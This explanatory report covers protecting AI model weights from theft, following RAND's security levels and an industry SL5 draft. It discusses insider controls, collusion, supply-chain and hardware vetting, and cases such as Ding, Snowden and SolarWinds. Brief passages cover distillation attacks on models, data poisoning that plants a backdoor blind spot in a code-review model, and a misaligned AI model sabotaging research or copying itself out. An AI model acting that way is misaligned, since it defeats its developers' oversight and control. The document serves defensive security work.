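# Matching security controls for AI model weights to different kinds of attacker

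## What are model weights, and how are their attackers and defences described?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers and puts them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the multipliers, and training is the process of adjusting them until the model's answers become useful. Because the weights hold the model's abilities, anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without its developer.

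Weights are stored as files containing very large tables of numbers. Most copies are in data centres, beside the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, but researchers sometimes keep copies on their laptops (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Lisa Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry task force that works to protect American AI developers from hostile states.

Stealing a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding data and research. Running a stolen model costs far less. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which a competent thief might infer from the weights.

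The theft is also hard to undo. A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and suspend accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy in somebody else's data centre. Thiergart adds that the new holder can strip out the safety training the developer added before release. The new holder can also copy the file again, without loss, for anyone who wants it. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Detecting a theft after the copy is complete therefore has limited value, except to stop the next one.

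The large size of model weights helps defenders. RAND estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need terabytes of storage, and expected this to grow. A transfer that large takes time and stands out in network records, so defenders can look for it or block it with an output-rate cap, which limits how much data can leave the system in a given time. Legitimate work also rarely requires anyone to read the whole file, because customers need only the model's answers and most researchers need only to run or adjust the model.

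A model's large file size protects it less than the number of terabytes suggests. Versions that store each weight in only four bits still perform decently, and a portion of the weights may be enough to retain dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful file is at least ten times smaller than the full one. Size also makes little difference to someone who physically steals the drives.

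*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studied the theft of techniques and know-how for building AI models, and found them much harder to contain than weights. Unlike weights, some fit into a few lines of code. They are in documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through an overheard phone call or, as the paper notes, a glimpse of a screen. A company can prevent a whole class of attacks by keeping its weights off every laptop, but it can hardly confine its researchers' ideas to a server. Stolen weights can be used at once, whereas a stolen training method is worth little to a thief without computing power and engineers, though it may improve every model that a well-equipped thief builds afterwards.

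### Six attributes of an attacker

An attacker profile lists where an attacker stands on each of six attributes, without adding them up. This is more informative than ranking attackers by strength, which hides the fact that a defence can work against one attacker and not another. For example, a burglar, an intelligence agency and a disgruntled engineer might all want the same file, but a lock that stops the burglar does little against the engineer.

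Authorised access is permission to enter the building, log in to the systems or work with the weights. An insider is someone who misuses that access, whether by choice, for pay or under threat. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from the company.

Patience is the ability to prepare or continue an operation for months or years before it produces results. RAND describes intelligence services that train people before they apply for sensitive jobs, so that they look like ordinary strong candidates. A software contributor can similarly gain a project's trust long before adding anything harmful. In 2024, a common Linux tool for remote login turned out to contain a deliberate backdoor, a hidden way in, which one of the project's maintainers had unknowingly incorporated.

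An attacker with technical skill can find and exploit flaws that others miss. The most prized are zero-days, software flaws that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The team behind Operation Triangulation used four of them to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky.

Physical reach means getting to the machines. A crew broke into a data centre in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.

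Legal reach is a government's power to compel a company, its suppliers or its staff to hand over data or give access. An agency with this power does not need to find a software flaw or break into a building. Around 2000, for example, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) used a wiretap tool called Carnivore to monitor internet use under court authorisation.

The last attribute, money, can partly substitute for the others. A rich buyer without technical skill can purchase a zero-day for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to market prices RAND collected. Attackers can also buy access. In 2023, US authorities arrested two Navy sailors and accused them of passing sensitive military information to China for bribes. Money seems a poorer substitute for legal reach, since a private buyer cannot purchase the power to issue a court order.

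Serious operations combine several attributes. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, relied on at least four zero-days. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers also set up front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic with a USB stick into the plant. The operation took skill, money, patience and physical reach. A defence against any one of these might have stopped it, or might only have led the attackers to try another method.

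### RAND's catalogue of attacks

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. The study draws on published literature and interviews with about 30 experts (the methodology chapter lists 32, the conclusion 31). They were government security specialists, security professionals from industry, staff of frontier AI companies, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The study covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights, but not sabotage of a model or misuse through its ordinary public interface.

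RAND used these sources to compile a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is one specific way of getting closer to the weights, such as bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw, and a real operation usually combines several. RAND included a vector if there was evidence that it had succeeded in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts described cases that had never become public.

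| Category | Number of vectors | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption it relies on |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, badly protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
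| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from a device's electrical emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that holds sensitive data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion |

Twelve of the 38 attack vectors involve buildings and people, so a purely digital defence would miss them. Another three go through the supply chain, which is all the outside hardware, software, services and vendors an organisation depends on.

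One vector on the list, model distillation, copies a model's abilities without touching the weights file. An attacker sends the model large numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The attacker can look much like a paying customer, so controls on who may read the weights do not stop distillation.

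RAND then asked its experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each vector was to succeed for attackers of different strength. They were to assume that the target was an average technology company with only widely available protections. Eight vectors scored 1 for all but the two strongest categories of attacker, so a company could reasonably ignore them unless it expects attacks from foreign intelligence services as well as criminals and insiders. The scores are rough. RAND describes them as a centre of expert opinion, not an average, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about break-ins, espionage and supply chains. The scores are therefore least reliable for state operations, which also have the least public evidence.

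### Operational capacities and security levels

RAND compares attackers by sorting their operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The categories combine staff, expertise, funding and access into one simplified scale, and each includes the capacities of those below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which set an approximate upper limit for each category.

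| Category | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
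| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for OC3 describe the outside gang. An insider in the same category has much less money and expertise but starts with significant access, for example as a senior member of the research team. From OC4 upwards, the definitions also include state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

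Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror the five categories. Each is a level of protection defined by the operations it should defeat:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable ones.

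RAND changed the wording at SL5 out of caution, and some of the experts it consulted thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimated to be the minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so an organisation at SL3 has also implemented everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND offers them for calibration and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

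In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, repeated the point in a later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few working on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She based this on her own dealings with the companies, which do not publish such assessments.

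### From attribute to vector to control

An attacker's attributes matter because they make certain attack vectors available. A control is any technical, physical, staffing or legal measure that prevents, slows or reveals theft. It works by closing one or more of those vectors or making them slower to use, though at least one nearly always remains open.

A researcher whose job includes opening the weights file could accept a bribe to steal it. Here the attribute is authorised access and the vector is bribery, and the researcher only has to copy the file. Under RAND's benchmark for SL3, even authorised users have no direct read access. The researcher can still use the model, but only through a program that runs it and returns limited results. Making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

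There are still ways to steal the weights. The program may be badly designed. For example, if a function returns a single weight on request, someone could get all of them by calling it enough times. The people who approve copies might collude. Attackers who break into the data centre don't need to go through the program, so stopping them depends on guards, locks and encryption.

A control's coverage is the set of attributes it protects against. In the example the coverage is narrow, and buying more of the same control would not widen it. RAND similarly says of its nine categories that extra spending on defences against unauthorised code does not make up for a gap in physical security or in defences against espionage, because each category can be an independent route to the weights.

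Anyone who has to protect a model needs to know which controls address which attributes, and what each control leaves unprotected. They also need to know whether a single security level, which reports protection as one number, can show that a defence works against attackers who differ in kind.

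## Which controls limit insiders who already have access?

Most security measures distinguish staff from outsiders. A guard checks badges, a login page checks passwords, and encryption makes a stolen file useless to anyone without the key. These measures do little to stop an engineer who works on the model, because she has a badge and a password, and the company's systems decrypt the weights for her so that she can do her job.

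RAND's SL2 benchmark consists largely of such measures, and its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND names as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL2 constrains staff a little by keeping the weights off laptops and recording every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit. But the entire relevant development team can still have access, and the log mostly helps investigators after someone has taken a copy of the weights.

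Protection against insiders starts at SL3. Insider controls also help against some outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's laptop gets the employee's access.

### Limiting what each person can reach

Access minimisation means reducing how many people, devices and programs can reach the weights, and limiting what each can do. SL3 bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly, so the company has to give researchers another way to do their jobs.

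One control is to let insiders use the model only through a small set of functions that the security team has checked. The function behind a chatbot, for example, accepts text and returns text. Researchers who train the model further need more than that, so RAND suggests two extra functions for trusted staff, neither of which returns a weight. One runs an input through the model and returns the output of the last layer. The other runs the calculation backwards and returns gradients, the numbers that show how a change to the input would change the result.

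Designing safe functions is harder than it looks. Training relies on a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's answers are from the right ones. A researcher might reasonably ask to supply her own formula and get back the score. RAND warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights this way, presumably by writing a formula whose score reveals a little about them each time it runs.

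Some research needs custom code that is too varied to check in advance. SL3 permits this code to run on a server that holds the weights if the output rate is capped. Engineers who need unlimited output can work in an isolated room, where they may run any code and look at anything, but the computers have no outside connections and no storage device may enter or leave. This protection relies on people being able to carry out only a little in memory or on paper. Such rooms are expensive for a large staff, and RAND thinks it may become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

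SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access. At most 100 may run custom code with limited output, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and no outside service gets access to the weights. These rules would disrupt current practice because many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, give the user full access to the weights.

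The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far companies should cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others said that such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND says that restricted interfaces reduce the need for cuts, because they limit what each person can do with the weights. That seems right for researchers, since 100 people who can only request a calculation are probably less dangerous than 20 who can copy the file. But the comparison leaves out the engineers who maintain the restricted functions and could change what those functions return.

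### Requiring a second person

Two-person integrity is the main defence against those engineers. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND stresses that there must be no way to bypass this approval, such as a command that forces a change through or access to the files outside the usual tools. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they go ahead. SL3 also requires joint approval for copying the full weights, and that approval covers only a number of copies fixed in advance.

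SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a proposed change to the code that handles the weights can be approved, so that several colleagues can see the change and block it. It also requires guards and digital systems to prevent any individual, or even a pair, from reaching the machines without further approval.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads, extends these rules to the most sensitive systems. It requires dual authorisation for privileged operations on the most capable models and on the encryption keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must be a weight custodian, someone with the highest level of internal clearance. The company can enforce the rule with software that waits for both approvals. It can also use split knowledge, where each person holds only part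 of a secret and neither part works alone.

The draft applies a similar rule to rooms. All equipment with access to the protected models sits in "Red Zones", which are hardened areas modelled on US government facilities for classified information. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone without the highest clearance, including senior staff one level down and visiting repair technicians, needs a continuous escort. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can follow a colleague in.

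### How collusion weakens a two-person rule

A thief can defeat a two-person rule by finding an accomplice. The chance of finding one depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access has a 1% chance of being recruitable, independent of the others.

For a group of *n* people who each have probability *p*, the chance of at least one recruit is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get the chance of at least two, subtract the chance of exactly one, which is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). With *p* at 1%, the results are:

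| People with access | At least one recruit | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 7.9% |

Requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of about 11 in a group of 20, but by little more than half in a group of 100. Even with a three-person rule, the risk for a group of 100 is 7.9%, higher than for a group of 20 with a two-person rule. This supports the experts who wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, at least among those who can approve each other's copies or code.

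The table assumes that a recruit can choose who approves her request. If the company instead chooses the approver at random, and exactly two of 100 people are recruits, one recruit's request has only a 1 in 99 chance of reaching the other. Every request that reaches an honest colleague might expose her. Permanent pairs also look good in theory. If 100 people work in 50 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair consists of two recruits is only 0.5%.

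Permanent partners, however, have years to learn whether they can trust each other to commit a crime. US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce recommends considering rotation to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation makes a criminal partnership harder to form, but over enough shifts it will also pair two people whom an outsider recruited separately. Selecting partners at random for each request partly avoids both problems.

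All these figures depend on recruitments being independent, which is doubtful when a single organisation does the recruiting. Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service has a 5% chance of targeting the company and, if it does, a 20% chance of recruiting each employee. Each person's overall risk is still 1%. In a group of 20, the chance of at least one recruit falls from 18% to about 5%, because the service usually doesn't target the company. But the chance of at least two rises from 1.7% to 4.7%. If the service recruits anybody, there is a 94% chance that it recruits at least two people.

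Recruiters can also keep their recruits from knowing about each other. RAND points out that recruiters need not say whom they work for and can fit their story to the listener. They might pose as campaigners for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, and promise to slow AI down to one who wants that. Both employees could end up working for the same government without realising it.

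Threats raise the 1% figure. A person who would refuse any bribe may give in when a relative is in danger. States can jail people, and RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where somebody lives. Recruiters can also create their own leverage by persuading an employee to copy one file that seems unimportant and then threatening to report it. Relying on a very small group alone is therefore risky, because attackers can concentrate their threats on as few as 20 custodians. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive materials.

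An attacker may not need to recruit anyone to get past a two-approval rule. The software only checks that two accounts were used, so a hacker who controls two employees' devices can propose a change from one and approve it from the other. RAND gives this as the reason for SL4's 24-hour delay, which prevents an attacker from doing both while the staff are asleep.

The delay still depends on someone reviewing the change. An honest approver who approves every request without reading it adds almost no protection, and people who approve dozens of harmless changes a week have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A company could test its approvers by planting harmful changes and counting how many they approve. RAND recommends a similar test in which the security team stages attacks to see whether employees report suspicious activity.

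### Vetting and monitoring staff

Vetting is meant to lower the chance that anyone with access can be recruited. SL3 calls for background checks on all employees, and for extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests and a programme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND says it is unclear how well integrity tests predict behaviour, but that some forms have deterred misconduct.

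Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close it comes to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Obligations build up from level to level:

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
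| SenL-4 | Notice of travel, acceptance of dual authorisation, and interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for weight custodians, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone also fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. Full screening is repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND's SL3 screens more often, every six months, but the draft adds continuous monitoring between screenings.

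A private employer can use only sources lawfully open to it, and the draft calls private-sector vetting "inherently limited". It leaves open whether developers will need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

Government vetting also misses some spies. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND lists her alongside Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied purely for money. Vetting is even less effective against job candidates whom intelligence services have prepared in advance.

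Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that the checks miss. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. An easy way to report suspicions is therefore worth having. But in most cases nobody seems to have noticed anything, and the figure covers only thieves who were eventually convicted.

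Automated monitoring tracks actions, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging a colleague's character. At SL3, the organization combines searches for unusual traffic with manual checks of sampled activity, and tells employees about the monitoring to deter misuse. Restricted interfaces make monitoring easier, because when legitimate users send only a few types of request, anything else stands out. At SL4, any communication that doesn't match a small set of known uses raises an alert. The organization also hides some monitoring systems from most staff and protects the logs in hardware so that insiders can't erase their traces.

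Companies can also set traps called honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that triggers an alert when anyone opens it. SL3 includes honeypots, though RAND notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as an insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out. Their draft has no controls specific to this threat yet.

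### Ding, Li and Snowden

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took documents on chip design, joined the company in May 2019. He began copying three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to prosecutors in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account. He downloaded them to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before resigning, as VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. Google alerted the FBI, and The Wire China reports that officers broke down his door on 6 January 2024, about 20 months after the copying began.

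Checks at hiring would probably have found nothing, because the rival offer came years later. Repeated screening had a better chance, since VOA reports that while at Google he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another. A duty to declare second jobs would have helped only if he had declared them or somebody had checked. A two-person rule doesn't suit documents, because engineers cannot ask a colleague's permission every time they open one.

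Upload monitoring looks like the control that was most needed. SL3's rules for weights, if applied to design documents, would also have prevented the upload by keeping the file from him, but a company cannot withhold design documents from its designers.

Ding doesn't seem to have been a sophisticated attacker. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a ruling in which the trial judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although a Justice Department official described "a calculated breach of trust" in the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. If the judge is right, the case reflects worse on Google's controls, since they allowed even a clumsy thief to copy files for almost a year.

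A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison.

Miller (2026) reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. SL3 relies partly on warning employees that the company will prosecute them aggressively. A sentence this short makes that warning less frightening, although it still means prison and a ruined career.

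xAI made a comparable accusation in August 2025, when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI, then deleted records to hide this. It also alleges that he had recently sold about $7 million of xAI shares. If these allegations are accurate, the useful controls would have been a laptop that could not send files to personal storage and logs that its user could not delete.

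In both cases, the copying happened close to a departure, so a company could watch people more carefully, or cut their access, once they seem likely to leave. By the time someone hands in a resignation letter, the files may already have been copied. Large share sales or contact with a competitor might give an earlier sign, but many honest employees do these things too.

Edward Snowden's access was much broader. He was a contractor who administered computer systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and in 2013 he took a large collection of classified documents and gave them to journalists. Administrators can often read or copy what ordinary users cannot, because they run the machines that enforce the rules. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its administrators. In August he announced plans to cut their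 number by about 90%, mostly by automating their work. The collusion figures support this combination of a second person and a much smaller group.

Ding was convicted alone, xAI's lawsuit names only Li, and Snowden is not known to have had a willing accomplice. A two-person rule works best against insiders who act alone. But three cases cannot show how rare collusion is, especially since two insiders who cover for each other are harder to catch.

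Snowden's case also shows how a second person can help an insider without meaning to. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said a civilian colleague had typed his password at Snowden's computer, unaware that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the NSA is right, software that required approval from two accounts could have received both approvals from Snowden alone.

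## Which controls answer an attacker who can wait for years?

Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files, and by then his job had given him the access he needed. A patient attacker can start with no access and spend years acquiring it.

An intelligence service can hide a flaw in a product before the target buys it. It can get somebody hired at the target years before it wants anything from them. It can also break in, avoid notice, and wait until a better model reaches the servers.

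No single check covers all of these. For example, if a company compares its running software with a reference copy every night, the comparison exposes an intruder who has altered a program since installation. It can't detect a flaw that was already in the program when it was installed, because the reference copy has the same flaw, and it doesn't help against a planted employee.

### Vetting software and suppliers

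A supplier can already be under hostile control when a customer first considers it. In Operation Rubicon, one of RAND's examples, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. This gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades.

An attacker can also compromise an honest supplier. By September 2019, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence had entered the network of SolarWinds, which makes the network-monitoring software Orion. They tampered with the system that built Orion from its source code, and from March 2020 as many as 18,000 customers installed the compromised updates. The updates had genuine signatures because SolarWinds had signed them. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon among the organisations affected.

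Vetting starts with a software inventory, which RAND places at SL3. The inventory lists every program on the organisation's devices, so the organisation knows what to check and, when a product turns out to be compromised, which machines have it. The organisation also blocks software it knows to be a problem.

SL4 goes further with an allowlist, so devices with access run only approved programs. Each program needs a thorough security review first, unless there is an important business need for it. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they rely on too many other packages, so AI companies might use that exception often, which could let in the software that is hardest to check.

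Thiergart and colleagues set stricter rules for "Weight Enclaves", the isolated networks where systems work directly on the weights. Code can run there only after it has passed testing and received a cryptographic signature, so researchers cannot type in code and run it immediately.

A reviewer also has to check a program's dependencies, meaning the packages it relies on, the packages those rely on, and so on. In December 2022 an attacker replaced one dependency of a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and stole data from the machines that installed it. A reviewer who checked only PyTorch's own code would have missed this.

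Build provenance, a signed record of which source code went into a file and which system built it, addresses the step that failed at SolarWinds. The industry framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels for how hard that record should be to forge. RAND's SL4 benchmark specifies SLSA Level 3 for all software. At that level, the build runs on a hardened platform and the build steps cannot access the key that signs the record. These protections would have made the SolarWinds attack harder, although an attacker who controls the platform could still sign a false record.

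RAND calls SLSA "far from a guarantee". SLSA gives partial assurance about how a file was built, but it cannot rule out tampering with the source code or a supplier who deliberately wrote malicious code. A file can also meet Level 3 while relying on packages that don't, so somebody still has to check the whole dependency tree. SLSA has since added a separate track for source code, but a record of who wrote and approved a line of code cannot show that the person who wrote it was honest.

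A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the compression library XZ Utils for about two years and became one of its maintainers. In 2024, the contributor added a backdoor that threatened remote logins on Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

Companies also review the firms that supply their software. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security as strong as the organisation's own. But attackers can also get in through a supplier's vendors. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ used one of Okta's vendors to breach Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The breach exposed up to 366 of Okta's customers.

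Thiergart and colleagues therefore want contracts to pass security requirements down to subcontractors, with checks that extend to fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. They also want an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, and they assign outside developers the same sensitivity levels as staff. These measures are hard to apply to free software. A volunteer who maintains a small package usually has no contract with the companies that use it, and has little reason to accept a background check.

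The most drastic step is to build critical parts in-house. SL5 restricts software to what the organisation builds itself or gets from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues recommend custom development for critical components where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. The organisation would keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it could maintain the component itself.

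RAND warns organisations at the lower levels that security tools they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. Building in-house also means trusting employees instead of suppliers, which makes a planted engineer more valuable to an attacker.

Training data also needs vetting, since an attacker can plant harmful examples in it long before a developer collects it. Poisoned data might teach a code-review model to overlook a particular backdoor. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and having people review anything flagged. They concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

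### Vetting hardware

Buyers can seldom inspect a chip's design, and they can't replace its circuits with a software update. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for audits of the source code behind all hardware, and describes network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap.

Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, to be able to stop the host computer from reading their memory and to reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. They also want the chips to support attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity and of the software it started with. Chip makers have to include these features before they send a design for manufacture, so AI companies need to state their requirements years ahead and write them into purchase contracts.

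The draft also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture. Someone who can alter a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections.

Before accepting the chips, the company tests a random sample to confirm that the security features work. The chance that the sample includes an altered chip depends on the share of chips the attacker altered, and can be calculated with the formula used earlier for recruits in a group. If 1% of a large shipment is altered, and the test always recognises an altered chip, a sample of 300 finds at least one about 95% of the time. If the attacker altered only 10 chips in 100,000, the same sample finds one about 3% of the time.

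Even 3% is a high estimate, because a good backdoor might leave every tested feature working until it receives a secret signal. Sample testing seems better suited to finding design mistakes and widespread faults than to finding a few carefully altered chips.

Physical inspections are meant to find parts that somebody has added or swapped. Thiergart and colleagues propose X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards. At SL5, RAND adds frequent inspections (for example, weekly) for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. These checks could reveal an extra component on a circuit board, but are much less likely to reveal a small change among the billions of transistors inside a chip.

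Thiergart and colleagues require at least two network encryptors from different suppliers, connected in series, wherever two SL5 facilities exchange data. The first device encrypts the data and the second encrypts the result, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. If the second has a backdoor, its maker can recover only data that the first has already encrypted. If the first has a backdoor and leaks information in its output, the second encrypts the leak.

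If each supplier had a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the other, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But one flaw could defeat both devices if they share a chip or a software library. The draft requires different manufacturers but does not explicitly require different parts inside the devices.

Using several suppliers can also increase the risk of theft. If a company runs complete copies of its model on two brands of server, and a flaw in either would expose the weights, the same 5% chance of compromise for each brand means a 9.75% chance that at least one is compromised. A second supplier still protects the company against shortages, but it helps keep the weights secret only if an attacker must get past both suppliers' products.

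### People placed years in advance

RAND calls training job applicants in advance "candidate placement". Against a target with only basic protections, the experts gave the three weakest categories of attacker up to a 20% chance of succeeding with it (a score of 1), OC4 operations a 40 to 60% chance (a score of 3), and OC5 operations a chance of more than 80% (a score of 5).

An intelligence service can train people years before it knows which company it will want to infiltrate. RAND points out that many organisations choose applicants by similar criteria, so the service can then adjust its trainees' preparation slightly. This spreads the cost of training over many possible targets. One of RAND's examples is Marcus Klingberg, who passed research on biological and chemical weapons to the Soviet Union while he was deputy head of an Israeli research institute.

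Rescreening catches changes in a person's life, such as new debts or a new foreign contact. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, people are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. If a change happens at a random moment, the next screening is on average nine months away at the lowest level and six and a half months away at the highest. Continuous monitoring may catch the change sooner. A move to a more sensitive job also triggers a new screening.

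Rescreening a planted employee may turn up nothing new, because the deception was complete before the first interview. An investigator who asks the same questions and phones the same referees will probably hear the same answers, so the fifth screening may add almost nothing to the first. If the screenings were independent and each had a 10% chance of exposing a false history, five would expose it 41% of the time, but they are not independent. A different investigator who checks original records could do better than one who repeats the same checks.

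KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, reported a much cruder case in July 2024. It had hired a software engineer after four video interviews, a background check and calls to his references, but he was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. KnowBe4's monitoring software caught him when his new work laptop began loading malware. A more patient agent would have done the job honestly for a few years first.

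Access limits and second approvals are a better defence against such a person, since they apply to everyone, however good their record. The planted employee still has to get a second person's approval or find a way around the restricted interface. The weak point is that someone who performs well for long enough may be promoted and put in charge of the controls.

### Intruders who stay hidden

RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. In that time, an intruder can study the defences, collect passwords, or copy data slowly enough to stay under an output-rate cap. Hiring checks and supplier reviews don't find somebody who is already inside, so the defender has to cut off old access and search for signs of entry.

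SL3's permissions expire, so a login that an intruder stole last year may be useless today. This works well for forgotten accounts, but less well when the intruder controls an active researcher's laptop, because the intruder keeps access whenever the researcher renews hers.

Key rotation replaces cryptographic keys on a schedule. The company has to remove the intruder first, or the intruder can steal the new key too. Rotation also cannot protect a file that has already been stolen. A thief who copied the encrypted weights two years ago can still open that copy with the old key, so the company should destroy old keys once it no longer needs them.

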